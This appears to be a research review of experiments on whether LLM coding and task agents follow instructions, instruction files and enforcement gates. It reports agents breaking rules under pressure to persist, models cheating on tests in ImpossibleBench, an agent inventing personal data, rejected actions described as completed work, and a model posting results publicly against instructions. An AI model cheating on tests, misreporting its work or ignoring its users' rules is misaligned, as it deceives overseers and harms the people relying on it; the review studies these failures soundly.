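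Lee and colleagues also had scripted users reply during the task. One user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, without mentioning safety. With this user, the violation rate in the three open-weight models fell from 68.8% to 41.7%. With a user who told the agent to handle the matter and expressed trust in it, the rate was 65.3%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that only a questioning user brings the rate back down. However, when the software merely reported that the user had not responded, the rate was 47.2%, and its difference from 41.7% could be due to chance. In every condition with a user, the agent also paused for approval before its first change to a file or database. This pause did not block forbidden actions, but it may have made the agents more cautious, so some of the apparent benefit of questioning may come from the interruption.

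Another instruction told agents to keep a written record of their actions and the basis for each decision. Across the three models tested, it lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% in runs without a user. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate stayed at 54.2%, even though the agent wrote the record in all 48 runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents programming tasks that they can pass only by cheating on the tests. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more. A stricter instruction sharply reduced cheating in some models, including strong ones.

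### The number and placement of rules

Each of these experiments tests one main instruction or a small set of rules, but a deployed agent may have many more to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected agent instructions that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. The same problem could affect coding agents, whose users often keep their rules in instruction files.

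Adding rules makes a model less likely to follow each one. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, tested whether 20 models could include between 10 and 500 specified keywords in a text. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' scores stayed stable up to a certain number of keywords, then fell more sharply. A developer who adds rules one at a time might therefore not notice any harm until the list is too long.

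Other models get worse at much lower instruction counts. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed 88% of its instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. The weakest model fell from 56% to 39%. Having the models revise their replies raised the scores with ten instructions by at most 4 points.

Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one rule at a time. The model always obeyed a ban on commas, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. When writing code, it always included a required description of each function, but kept variable names within a length limit only 79% of the time. Rules that require counting seem to be harder to follow, even when given alone, though ordinary software can easily check them.

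Listing requirements separately may help models follow them. In *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that only described a writing task with prompts that also listed its requirements separately. The average compliance score rose from 81.9% to 91.6% in Mixtral-8x7B and from 82.6% to 91.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, which closed about half of each model's gap to full compliance.

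Purpura and colleagues attribute this to separating the requirements from the task. But their list also repeated the requirements and sometimes made them more explicit. For example, if the task was to choose an appealing title for a post, the list added that the text had to be a title, be appealing and suit the post. These requirements came from the same questions that a language model then used to score the reply, so the prompt with the list included the scoring criteria. A fairer test of layout would put exactly the same requirements in a paragraph in one prompt and in a list in the other.

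Other models then rewrote the list repeatedly, which raised the average score by about another five points. This figure is probably too high, because the procedure kept the best-scoring version, or the original if none did better. The experiment also covers only single replies from two small models, so it doesn't show whether a list of rules keeps its effect over dozens of actions.

Longer tasks create a further difficulty. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot tasks. As tasks became longer, poor planning and memory problems, including forgotten constraints, accounted for a larger share of the failures. In one failed run, an agent filling in a contact form invented a name and email address despite instructions not to make up personal information.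 Wang and colleagues attribute this to a false assumption about what was acceptable, so a reminder of the rule might not have prevented it.

The experiments lengthened some tasks by adding necessary steps and others by combining several tasks into one. Combining tasks also gives the agent more instructions to remember, so it may have forgotten some constraints because of the number of rules as well as the number of steps.

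## Evidence from deployed coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot read and edit a project's files and run commands. Developers give them standing rules in an instruction file, a text file stored with the project's code. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Copilot reads copilot-instructions.md, and Codex and several other agents read AGENTS.md. Developers can write the file by hand or have the agent generate it with a built-in command. The agent loads the file at the start of each session, so developers don't have to repeat the rules for every task.

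Whether rules are loaded into an agent's context matters, because the agent may not look for them itself. Some open-source projects keep a separate policy on contributions made with AI. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that agents opened this policy in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories for *Agent READMEs* (2025). The median length ranged from 336 words for Codex to 535 for Copilot. In a sample of 332 files, 76% covered testing, 71% covered details such as coding style, and 68% described the project's architecture. Only about 15% mentioned security, and a similar share performance. A typical file might tell the agent which command runs the tests, how to name functions and which folder holds the main program.

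These files also tend to grow. Developers had revised between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the agent, typically with one to three days between changes. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three agents. Models often follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules rises, so continually adding rules could gradually make agents less likely to follow the older ones.

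### Whether agents follow the files

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether coding agents followed instructions in real projects. They extracted 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of instruction files and kept the 6,552 that seemed checkable from the files an agent had changed. This excluded instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for style errors), which leave no trace in the code. A language model wrote a checking script for each remaining instruction, and 4,123 scripts passed a quality test. The researchers ran these scripts on 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) made by agents.

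On average, agents complied with an instruction in about 60% of the commits it applied to. Most of the variation was between instructions, with some followed consistently and others never. This pattern may be due to small samples, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and 26% applied to only one, where the score must be 0% or 100%. Even if agents followed every instruction 60% of the time, about 28% of those with three commits would appear to be followed always or never. If the pattern is real, developers can learn which instructions need another form of control.

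The study also has no comparison without the instructions. If a project already indents its code with four spaces, an agent that copies the surrounding style will comply with a rule requiring four spaces even if it never reads the rule. The 60% is therefore a compliance rate, and the files' effect could be much smaller.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied two repositories that added a rule about four-space indentation while agents were already working there. After the rule was added, the share of new lines that broke it fell from 61% to 11% in the repository that used Claude Code and from 20% to 8% in the one that used Copilot. Part of these drops may have other causes, such as a new model or a cleanup of the existing code. Developers may also add a rule just after an unusually bad batch of code, in which case the next batch would probably have been better anyway.

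*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tests a rule that no agent would follow by accident. McMillan told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "@tracked". Without an instruction file, none of 1,669 functions contained the comment, so the compliance rate for this rule equals the instruction's effect.

Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. The evidence for little or no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files. Long files may therefore reduce compliance less than experiments with long lists of rules suggest, at least for one simple rule.

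The task mattered more, with a gap in compliance of 26 percentage points between two of the coding tasks. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance, so an agent that marked 90% of first functions would mark about 80% of fifteenth ones. This is a rough description because the decline wasn't steady and appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it.

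Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used a similar rule to test the effect of wording. They added it as the last line of real instruction files in 86 Python tasks and ran each task three times with each of four wordings. The direct version told the agent to add the comment to every function it added or modified. The second version gave a reason, that an audit system used the comment. The third began with "If you add or modify a Python function", and the fourth said never to add or modify a function without the comment. The shares of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment, in per cent, were:

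| Model | Harness | Direct | With reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen Code | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen Code | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All four sentences require the same behaviour, but replacing the direct version with the prohibition lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 54 points. Giving a reason lowered compliance in Sonnet 5 and raised it in gpt-oss-120b. Compliance varied even more between models. The direct wording was fairly dependable in Opus 5 but had almost no effect in Qwen3-Coder-Next, so testing it on one model can mislead a developer about how well it works on others. The harness may explain part of the difference between models, because both open-weight models ran only in Qwen Code.

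Tsuchida and colleagues advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing. In all three models where wording made a significant difference, the conditional instruction did worse than both the direct one and the one that gave a reason. However, they tested only one sentence of each type, so another conditional sentence might do better. They also count a whole session as a failure if a single comment is missing, so a 78% success rate for sessions with five functions would correspond to about 95% compliance per function if the functions were independent.

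### Obedience and benefit

An agent can follow an instruction without doing its task any better. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured both whether agents followed instructions and whether they completed their tasks. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The agents had to fix bugs or add features in real projects, and succeeded if their code passed a set of tests.

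The researchers tested coding agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories that had no instruction files. The researchers built the second, CTXbench, from 138 tasks in 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task once without a file and once with a file generated by a language model. On CTXbench, it also attempted each task once with the developers' own file.

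Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CTXbench, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, a difference as large as 2.4 points would arise by chance about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2). That p-value implies a rough 95% interval from a loss of one point to a gain of six, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

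The effect on the amount of work was clearer. The average numbers of steps and costs per CTXbench task were:

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 steps, $1.15 | 46.5 steps, $1.33 | 45.3 steps, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 steps, $0.38 | 13.1 steps, $0.57 | 13.6 steps, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 steps, $0.18 | 46.9 steps, $0.20 | 46.6 steps, $0.19 |
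| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.5 steps, $0.13 | 34.2 steps, $0.15 | 32.8 steps, $0.15 |

Averaged over the four models, the cost rose by 23% with a generated file and 19% with the developers' file. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files raised it by 20%.

Judging by the logs, much of this extra work came from following instructions. With a file, agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used repository-specific tools more often. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That difference exaggerates the instruction's effect, because a project whose file mentions uv is probably also set up to use it. The increase in testing and searching is better evidence, because it comes from comparing the same tasks with and without a file.

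Descriptions of the repository did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini used steps to search for and reread the instruction file, although its text was already in the prompt. Unneeded guidance can be a distraction, as with the worked examples that lowered accuracy in models that already wrote good reasoning steps.

As with written steps, the gain from an instruction also depends on how much the behaviour it asks for helps. Suppose an instruction file raises the share of runs in which the agent tests its code from 60% to 90%, and testing raises the chance of success by 5 points. That 30-point change in behaviour raises success by only 1.5 points, too little for the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues to detect.

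These benchmarks measure only part of what developers want. A team may want consistent function names, for example, even though the tests pass with any names. The results give reason to doubt that an instruction file will help an agent solve more tasks, but they don't show that the file's style rules are worthless.

Following an instruction can do harm when the instruction is wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes an experiment in which Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex an outdated instruction file. Without an added corrective sentence, the agents followed the file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A measure of compliance alone would have counted these runs as successes.

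### A smaller experiment with repeated runs

Unlike Gloaguen and colleagues, Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated each task three times. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. The agents had either no instruction file, the full file in the prompt, or topic files they could open when needed.

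Claude passed 53% of its runs without an instruction file, and 56% with either the full file or the topic files. Codex passed 59% without a file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the topic files. These results agree with the earlier finding of no clear benefit, but add little precision. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would have a 43% chance of missing a true 30-point effect. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks, and repeating the same tasks more times would help much less than adding new ones. For two of the repositories, the topic files also contained far more text than the full file, so that comparison changed both the content and the way the agent received it.

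Khatri also examined attempts that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built an entire code optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it knew the relevant rule but implemented the check incorrectly. An instruction file could hardly have prevented either mistake, since the agent already had the information it needed. When Khatri reran two such tasks with all three kinds of prompt, neither agent did better with the files.

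In one repository, the file did change how Claude worked. The file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran it an average of 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The result comes from five tasks, and Khatri found it only after looking for an explanation, but it is a plausible case of an instruction that saves time without making the code more correct.

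What an instruction file tells an agent to do may also help explain why studies disagree about costs. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla et al., 2026) reports that with an instruction file, agents' median completion time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and their average output fell from 5,745 to 4,591 tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files raised costs. A file that tells an agent to run more tests will tend to raise costs, whereas one that saves it a slow command or a long search can lower them.

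Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may have disagreed because one used Codex and the other used Claude, and different tasks are difficult for each. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that costs rose with both agents, so the choice of agent can't be the whole explanation.

### Reminders to persist and plan

Some developers have reported gains from a few general sentences, rather than the many rules in an instruction file. In 2025, OpenAI recommended that the prompt for every agent built with GPT-4.1 remind the model to keep working until the task is finished, to use its tools, and to plan. The *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* reports that prompting the model to plan explicitly raised its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 coding tasks, by 4%.

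OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide reports that prompting the model to plan explicitly raised its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4%. The figure comes from OpenAI's internal testing. If it means four percentage points, the model solved 20 more of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If each prompt was run once and the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about two points to a gain of ten. Comparing the runs task by task could narrow that range. GPT-4.1 also wasn't a reasoning model, so a current reasoning model would probably gain less from being asked to plan.

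In later experiments by Lee and colleagues, persistence improved solutions but doubled violations when a task was impossible within the rules. OpenAI's advice has also become less uniform. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers some wordings that make an agent more persistent and others that restrain it, including a limit of two tool calls for gathering information. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI still suggests that emphasising persistence and completeness can help. A reminder that helps an agent that stops too early could make an already persistent one continue when it should stop.

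OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring. IT Brief reported that in one internal evaluation, the agent was told to report its results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service, but posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's public instructions directed. Earlier models had not posted publicly, but they had given up on that part of the task, so this was not good evidence that they would obey the Slack instruction. The case shows that an explicit instruction can fail in use, but not how often, which would require a count of the runs in which agents had similar instructions and obeyed them.

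## Experiments that compare telling with enforcing and training

When an instruction proves unreliable, a developer can reword it, have software block the actions it forbids, or train the model to behave differently. Most experiments test only one of these options, so they can't show which works best. The three studies below each compare at least two.

### One record of progress, used in four ways

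In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) kept the task and the model the same and changed how the agent received the record of its progress. The agent managed an invented purchasing project. Its system prompt listed the steps, such as obtaining an insurance certificate, and their prerequisites. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order and cancelled one midway. To carry out a step, the agent had to write a line with the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message, so a program could score every action by exact matching.

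Each project contained the same traps. The user twice asked for a step that wasn't possible yet, twice mentioned a finished step without ordering a repeat, and once asked about the cancelled step. The user also once explicitly ordered the agent to redo a finished step. A run succeeded only if the agent booked the right work, and nothing else, throughout the project.

The four conditions were:

- **Transcript:** the agent had only the system prompt and the conversation so far.
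- **Checklist:** software added an accurate list of every step's status to each user message.
- **Directive:** software worked out which step the user meant and added one line about it, such as an instruction to carry it out or not to redo it.
- **Enforcement gate:** the agent received the same directives, and a program between the agent and its environment refused to record any booking that broke the rules.

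In one run, Qwen3-235B obtained the insurance certificate on turn 15. On turn 20, the user mentioned the delivery insurance again and gave a new work-order number, but didn't ask for anything to be redone. According to the system prompt, the agent should have confirmed that the step was finished and booked nothing. With the transcript, it booked the certificate a second time. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it anyway, another case of the knowing-doing gap. With the directive, it only confirmed the earlier booking. With the enforcement gate, it also made no new booking, so the gate had nothing to block.

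The success rates over 128 runs per condition, in per cent, were:

| Model and number of steps | Transcript | Checklist | Directive | Enforcement gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38 | 55 | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50 | 59 | 87 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 80 | 80 | 88 | 95 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 63 | 88 | 95 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 25 | 32 | 68 | 98 |
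| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32 | 36 | 75 | 97 |

For Qwen3-235B without reasoning, the checklist raised success on the ten-step projects by 17 percentage points, and the directive raised it by 46. The checklist helped less even though it displayed the exact state of the project, while the directives and the gate relied on a list of steps and prerequisites that the model itself had made from the plan, with occasional errors.

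Zhang and colleagues calculated that a program that booked every request without checking anything would score 99% behind the same gate, so the gate's 98% is not evidence that the agent obeyed. The gate's lead over the directive in Qwen3-235B depends on the scoring. The agent sometimes quoted the booking line while refusing, and the main scoring counted this as a booking. When the researchers counted such lines as refusals, the difference between the directive and the gate was no longer statistically significant in this model.

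In an earlier, 15-step version of the test, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85.4% of the directives not to do something, Qwen3-235B obeyed 94.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 180 it received. There were between five and six such directives per run. If violations were independent, Qwen3.6-35B would have obeyed all of them in about 41% of runs, by the pⁿ rule. It did so in 71%, so its violations were concentrated in fewer runs.

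### Why an accurate checklist was not enough

To find out why the agents repeated finished work, Zhang and colleagues went back to the turns where the user mentioned a finished step again. They kept the earlier conversation the same, changed one thing in the prompt and sampled eight new replies. The shares of replies that booked the step again, in per cent, included:

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
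|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 47 |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10 | 48 |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21 | 48 |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1 | 34 |
| Directive added to the system prompt | 9 | 53 |
| Agent's own earlier booking erased | 79 | 91 |

The same directive cut Qwen3-235B's error rate from 21% to 1% when it was in the user's message, but only to 9% when it was in the system prompt. A rule that seems too weak in the system prompt might therefore work if the harness repeats it at the relevant moment.

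When Qwen3-235B repeated a step, it usually confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead. In 42 of 52 repeats, its reply did not mention that the step was already done. Erasing the model's earlier booking raised the error rate to 79%, so it seems to have relied more on that booking than on the displayed list.

Many of Qwen3.6-35B's errors may come from the text format. In 58 of the 103 cases where it repeated a step, the model first wrote that the step was done and that it would not book the step again, and then wrote the booking line. In a version of the project where the agent acted through tool calls, it repeated only 2% of finished steps, even without a directive.

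The researchers also tested a system prompt that told the agent to keep its own list of finished and cancelled steps, which the software showed back to it on every turn. With this prompt, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of the ten-step projects and 79% of the 15-step ones, compared with 55% and 59% with the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state influences later behaviour more strongly than reading it. The agent still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 runs, but for a developer who can't add directives, an instruction to keep a record may be more useful than a better display.

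### What reasoning changed

The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before each reply succeeded in 80% of the ten-step projects from the transcript alone, compared with 38% for the version without reasoning. Success with the gate was already near its ceiling, so the differences between conditions shrank, and none between neighbouring conditions remained statistically significant on the ten-step projects. Because the two versions were trained differently, this comparison doesn't test the effect of asking one model to think.

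Reasoning helped only when the system prompt contained the relevant rule. An earlier version of the prompt left out the rule that each step should happen only once. With that prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B succeeded in 29% of ten-step projects from the transcript, about the same as the 27% without reasoning. A user who sends a new work order for a finished step might want it done again, so these failures weren't really disobedience.

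The cleanest test of the added sentence used DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the same sequence of requests in both conditions. With reasoning on, the sentence raised success from 16 to 32 of 32 runs. With reasoning off, it raised success from 4 to 11. The perfect score doesn't establish near-perfect reliability, because 32 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. Still, with reasoning on, the model clearly needed only one more rule in its prompt and no enforcement.

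### Where enforcement fails

An enforcement gate can block a wrong action, but it can't make the agent take the right one. With the gate in place, most of Qwen3-235B's remaining failures were steps it should have carried out but didn't. There were 68 such omissions across ten sets of runs. In 35 of them, the software had wrongly classified a permitted step as blocked, usually because the model had made a mistake when converting the plan.

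The gate also depends on identifying what the user wants. In the main experiment, the user's requests came from fixed templates. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword them, so that "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The share of requests that the software matched to the right step fell from 100% to 97.6%. Success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with directives alone, while the changes with the transcript and the checklist were within the range of chance. When the software confused two equipment steps, its directive stated that the requested work was already done. The agent followed the directive and left the work undone, which shows that an agent that follows directives more reliably is also more vulnerable to wrong ones.

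Deliberate errors in the record had a similar effect. Success behind the gate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per run, and to 41% with about two.

A rejected action can also mislead the user. In one set of runs, the gate rejected booking lines from Qwen3.6-35B 86 times, and 70 of those 86 replies looked like reports of completed work, because the agent learned of the rejection only on the next turn. When the software reported each rejection immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of the 89 replies after a rejection looked like reports of completed work.

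Rules can also leave gaps. In the version with tool calls, when asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the prerequisites, which the user hadn't requested, and then the step. The gate allowed every call because each one was permissible when it was made. Success was 88% both with the gate and with directives alone. A stricter gate that allowed only the requested step raised it to 96%.

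Results on two outside benchmarks were mixed. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, a gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% (95% interval for the gain: 4 to 26 points). Most of this gain may not have required enforcement, since success was 52% when the agent could see the relevant record and 49% when it got a warning it could override. Qwen3.6-35B gained nothing from the gate because it rarely attempted actions that violated the policy. The gate could have caught an error in only 3.5% of its runs.

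On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to act when a cue appears, the gate could lower scores. The hard part is recognising the cue in ordinary text, and the software had to do this before it could enforce anything. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when shown the record and 0.70 to 0.72 with the gates. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the transcript and 0.55 with a gate that enforced the software's judgement. That gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct, which would be a serious fault in any deployed system. The test covered only one simulated week, so the exact differences are uncertain.

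### Turning a procedure into rules

The gate in the purchasing project was built around one kind of task. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a more general language for rules about the order and content of tool calls. It is based on linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, the rule

G(search → F cite)

requires that whenever the agent calls the search tool, it must call the citation tool at some later point. G means "always" and F means "eventually". Other rules can require that one call comes before another, limit the number of calls, or check that a value in one call came from an earlier result.

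Each rule has a weight, and a completed run receives the score

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier examples must ask three suppliers for a price (weight 2), finish asking before it orders (weight 3) and place exactly one order (weight 1). If it asks one supplier, orders, and then asks two more, it breaks only the second rule and scores 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. With equal weights, it would score 0.67. The score therefore depends on how important someone judges each rule to be, and an agent can score high despite a serious violation.

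Software can also apply the same rules to a call before it runs. It could refuse the early order because the agent had asked only one supplier. It could not enforce the citation rule this way, because the agent might still cite a source at any point before the run ends.

### Failures of order, and the effect of blocking

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures that needed 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools had names such as "tool_a" and did simple arithmetic, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Without blocking, the models usually called the right tools about the right number of times, but often in the wrong order.

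The researchers then tried two forms of blocking. In the milder form, software blocked a call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. In the stricter form, the software ended the run if the agent kept breaking the same rule after three violations. The table gives the share of sequence checks passed and of correct answers without blocking, followed by the compliance scores:

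| Model | Sequence checks passed (%) | Correct answers (%) | Compliance, no blocking | Block and warn | Block and end run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62 | 99 | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69 | 43 | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 83 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29 | 51 | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 94 | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
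| Gemma-4-26B | 11 | 33 | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12 | 56 | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the sequence checks. Some models sent several calls at once when the procedure required them one after another. This is harmless with arithmetic tools, but not if one call places an order that depends on the result of another.

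The warnings improved compliance in five of the seven models. Compliance fell slightly in the two Qwen models, but the declines were small and the published results don't include confidence intervals, so they could be due to chance. An agent could override a warning by repeating the call, so the warnings were closer to well-timed reminders than to strict enforcement. The models rarely repeated a blocked call, so most of them evidently could correct the violation once warned. The proportion of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

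Ending the run lowered compliance in three models compared with no blocking. Kimi-K2.6's score fell by about 11 points, probably because an agent that has stopped can't complete the remaining steps. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping halfway can cause damage in real systems. For example, if the software ends the run after an agent has cancelled an old order but before it places the new one, the office has no order.

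### Telling a model to use only its evidence

Elkoussy and Perez also tested a written instruction against a checkable rule. Three models had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects, using tools to list folders and read files. One prompt was neutral, and a stricter one told the model to answer only from evidence it had retrieved or refuse. A program then checked whether every name, file path and number in the answer appeared in the model's tool results.

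The stricter prompt raised the share of answers that passed this check from 52% to 55% in Qwen3.5-9B, from 0% to 4% in Qwen3.5-397B and from 2% to 13% in Gemma-4-31B. These gains overstate the benefit, because most of the additional passes in the two larger models were refusals, which contain no names or numbers to check and so pass automatically. The share of answers that were both correct and supported stayed below 5% in all three models.

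Under the strict prompt, 59% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were correct but unsupported, which suggests that the model often answered from memory. The program's check is demanding, because a single unmatched name fails the whole answer, but a language model that judged the same answers accepted only 6%, compared with the program's 21%. The experiment shows that an instruction to rely on evidence can leave most answers unsupported. It compared only two prompts, so it can't show whether software that returned unsupported answers for revision would have worked better.

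### Training a model to follow procedures

The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 300 short procedures. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer, and a quarter from how closely the calls matched a reference solution.

On 39 tasks with a kind of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5% and compliance from 0.647 to 0.772. On the full benchmark, the trained model used 9 calls per task instead of 51. The model evidently learned more than a fixed list of calls. But these gains can't be attributed to the compliance score alone, because the other half of the reward also favoured correct and orderly solutions.

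Accuracy and compliance rose together here, whereas in *ReasonIF*, finetuning a model to obey rules about its reasoning trace came with some loss of accuracy. This is likely because following the procedure was the way to get the right answer in this benchmark, while writing a trace in capital letters doesn't help solve a problem. The trained model was still unreliable, getting 43% of the full benchmark's tasks wrong and never solving those that combined nested loops with branching.

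### Prompted and trained thinking

Training can also change whether thinking first improves a reply. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to write a plan before answering ordinary requests, such as a request for an essay outline. A separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scored the final reply but not the plan. For each model that learned to plan, the researchers trained another in the same way but without a plan.

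They also gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a system prompt that told it to plan its reply before answering. The scores on two tests of chat and one of creative writing, with language models as judges, were:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no instruction to plan | 42.0 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama 70B, instructed to plan | 21.8 | −14.5 | 54.8 | 20.7 |
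| Llama 8B, trained without planning | 46.7 | 33.2 | 84.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained to plan | 52.3 | 38.1 | 80.9 | 57.1 |

The instruction to plan nearly halved the 70B model's average score. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models need the training to benefit from thinking. But the comparison with the 8B models exaggerates how much planning contributes. The 8B model trained without planning scored 15.5 points higher than the 70B model without the instruction, and planning added only 2.4 more. The test also used a single wording of the instruction and a model from 2024, so it doesn't show that telling models to plan generally makes them worse.

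A better comparison uses the same model before and after training. Asking for a plan in the prompt lowered the pretrained models' average scores over seven benchmarks, from 3.4 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.9 to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. After reinforcement learning, the versions trained with planning averaged about three points more than those trained without it, with 28.7 compared with 25.4 for Llama and 36.4 compared with 33.5 for Qwen.

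An added instruction could slightly improve the scores of a model that had already learned to plan. When the trained Llama model's plan was short, the researchers' software appended a sentence telling it to re-analyse the plan. The model's average score on three chat tests rose from 35.4 to 37.5. Cutting the plans off before 128 tokens lowered the average to 27.2.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to plan also lowered its score on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, from 75.6 to 57.1. The version trained without planning fell to 61.2, so planning wasn't the main cause. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether a reply obeyed a precise instruction such as a ban on commas. Training can therefore improve the behaviour it rewards while making a model worse at following other instructions in its prompt.

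### Costs, and when a sentence is enough

An added sentence uses few tokens, but the checklist in the purchasing projects increased the agent's total token use by 34% with ten steps and 58% with 15, because every new copy of the list stayed in the conversation. Directives and the gate led to shorter replies, which reduced the agent's token use by 8% and 21%. The additional calls that matched requests to steps offset at most all of this saving with ten steps, and part of it with 15. These figures exclude the work of building and maintaining the software. For a system such as AgentLTL, someone who knows the procedure also has to write the rules and correct them when the procedure changes.

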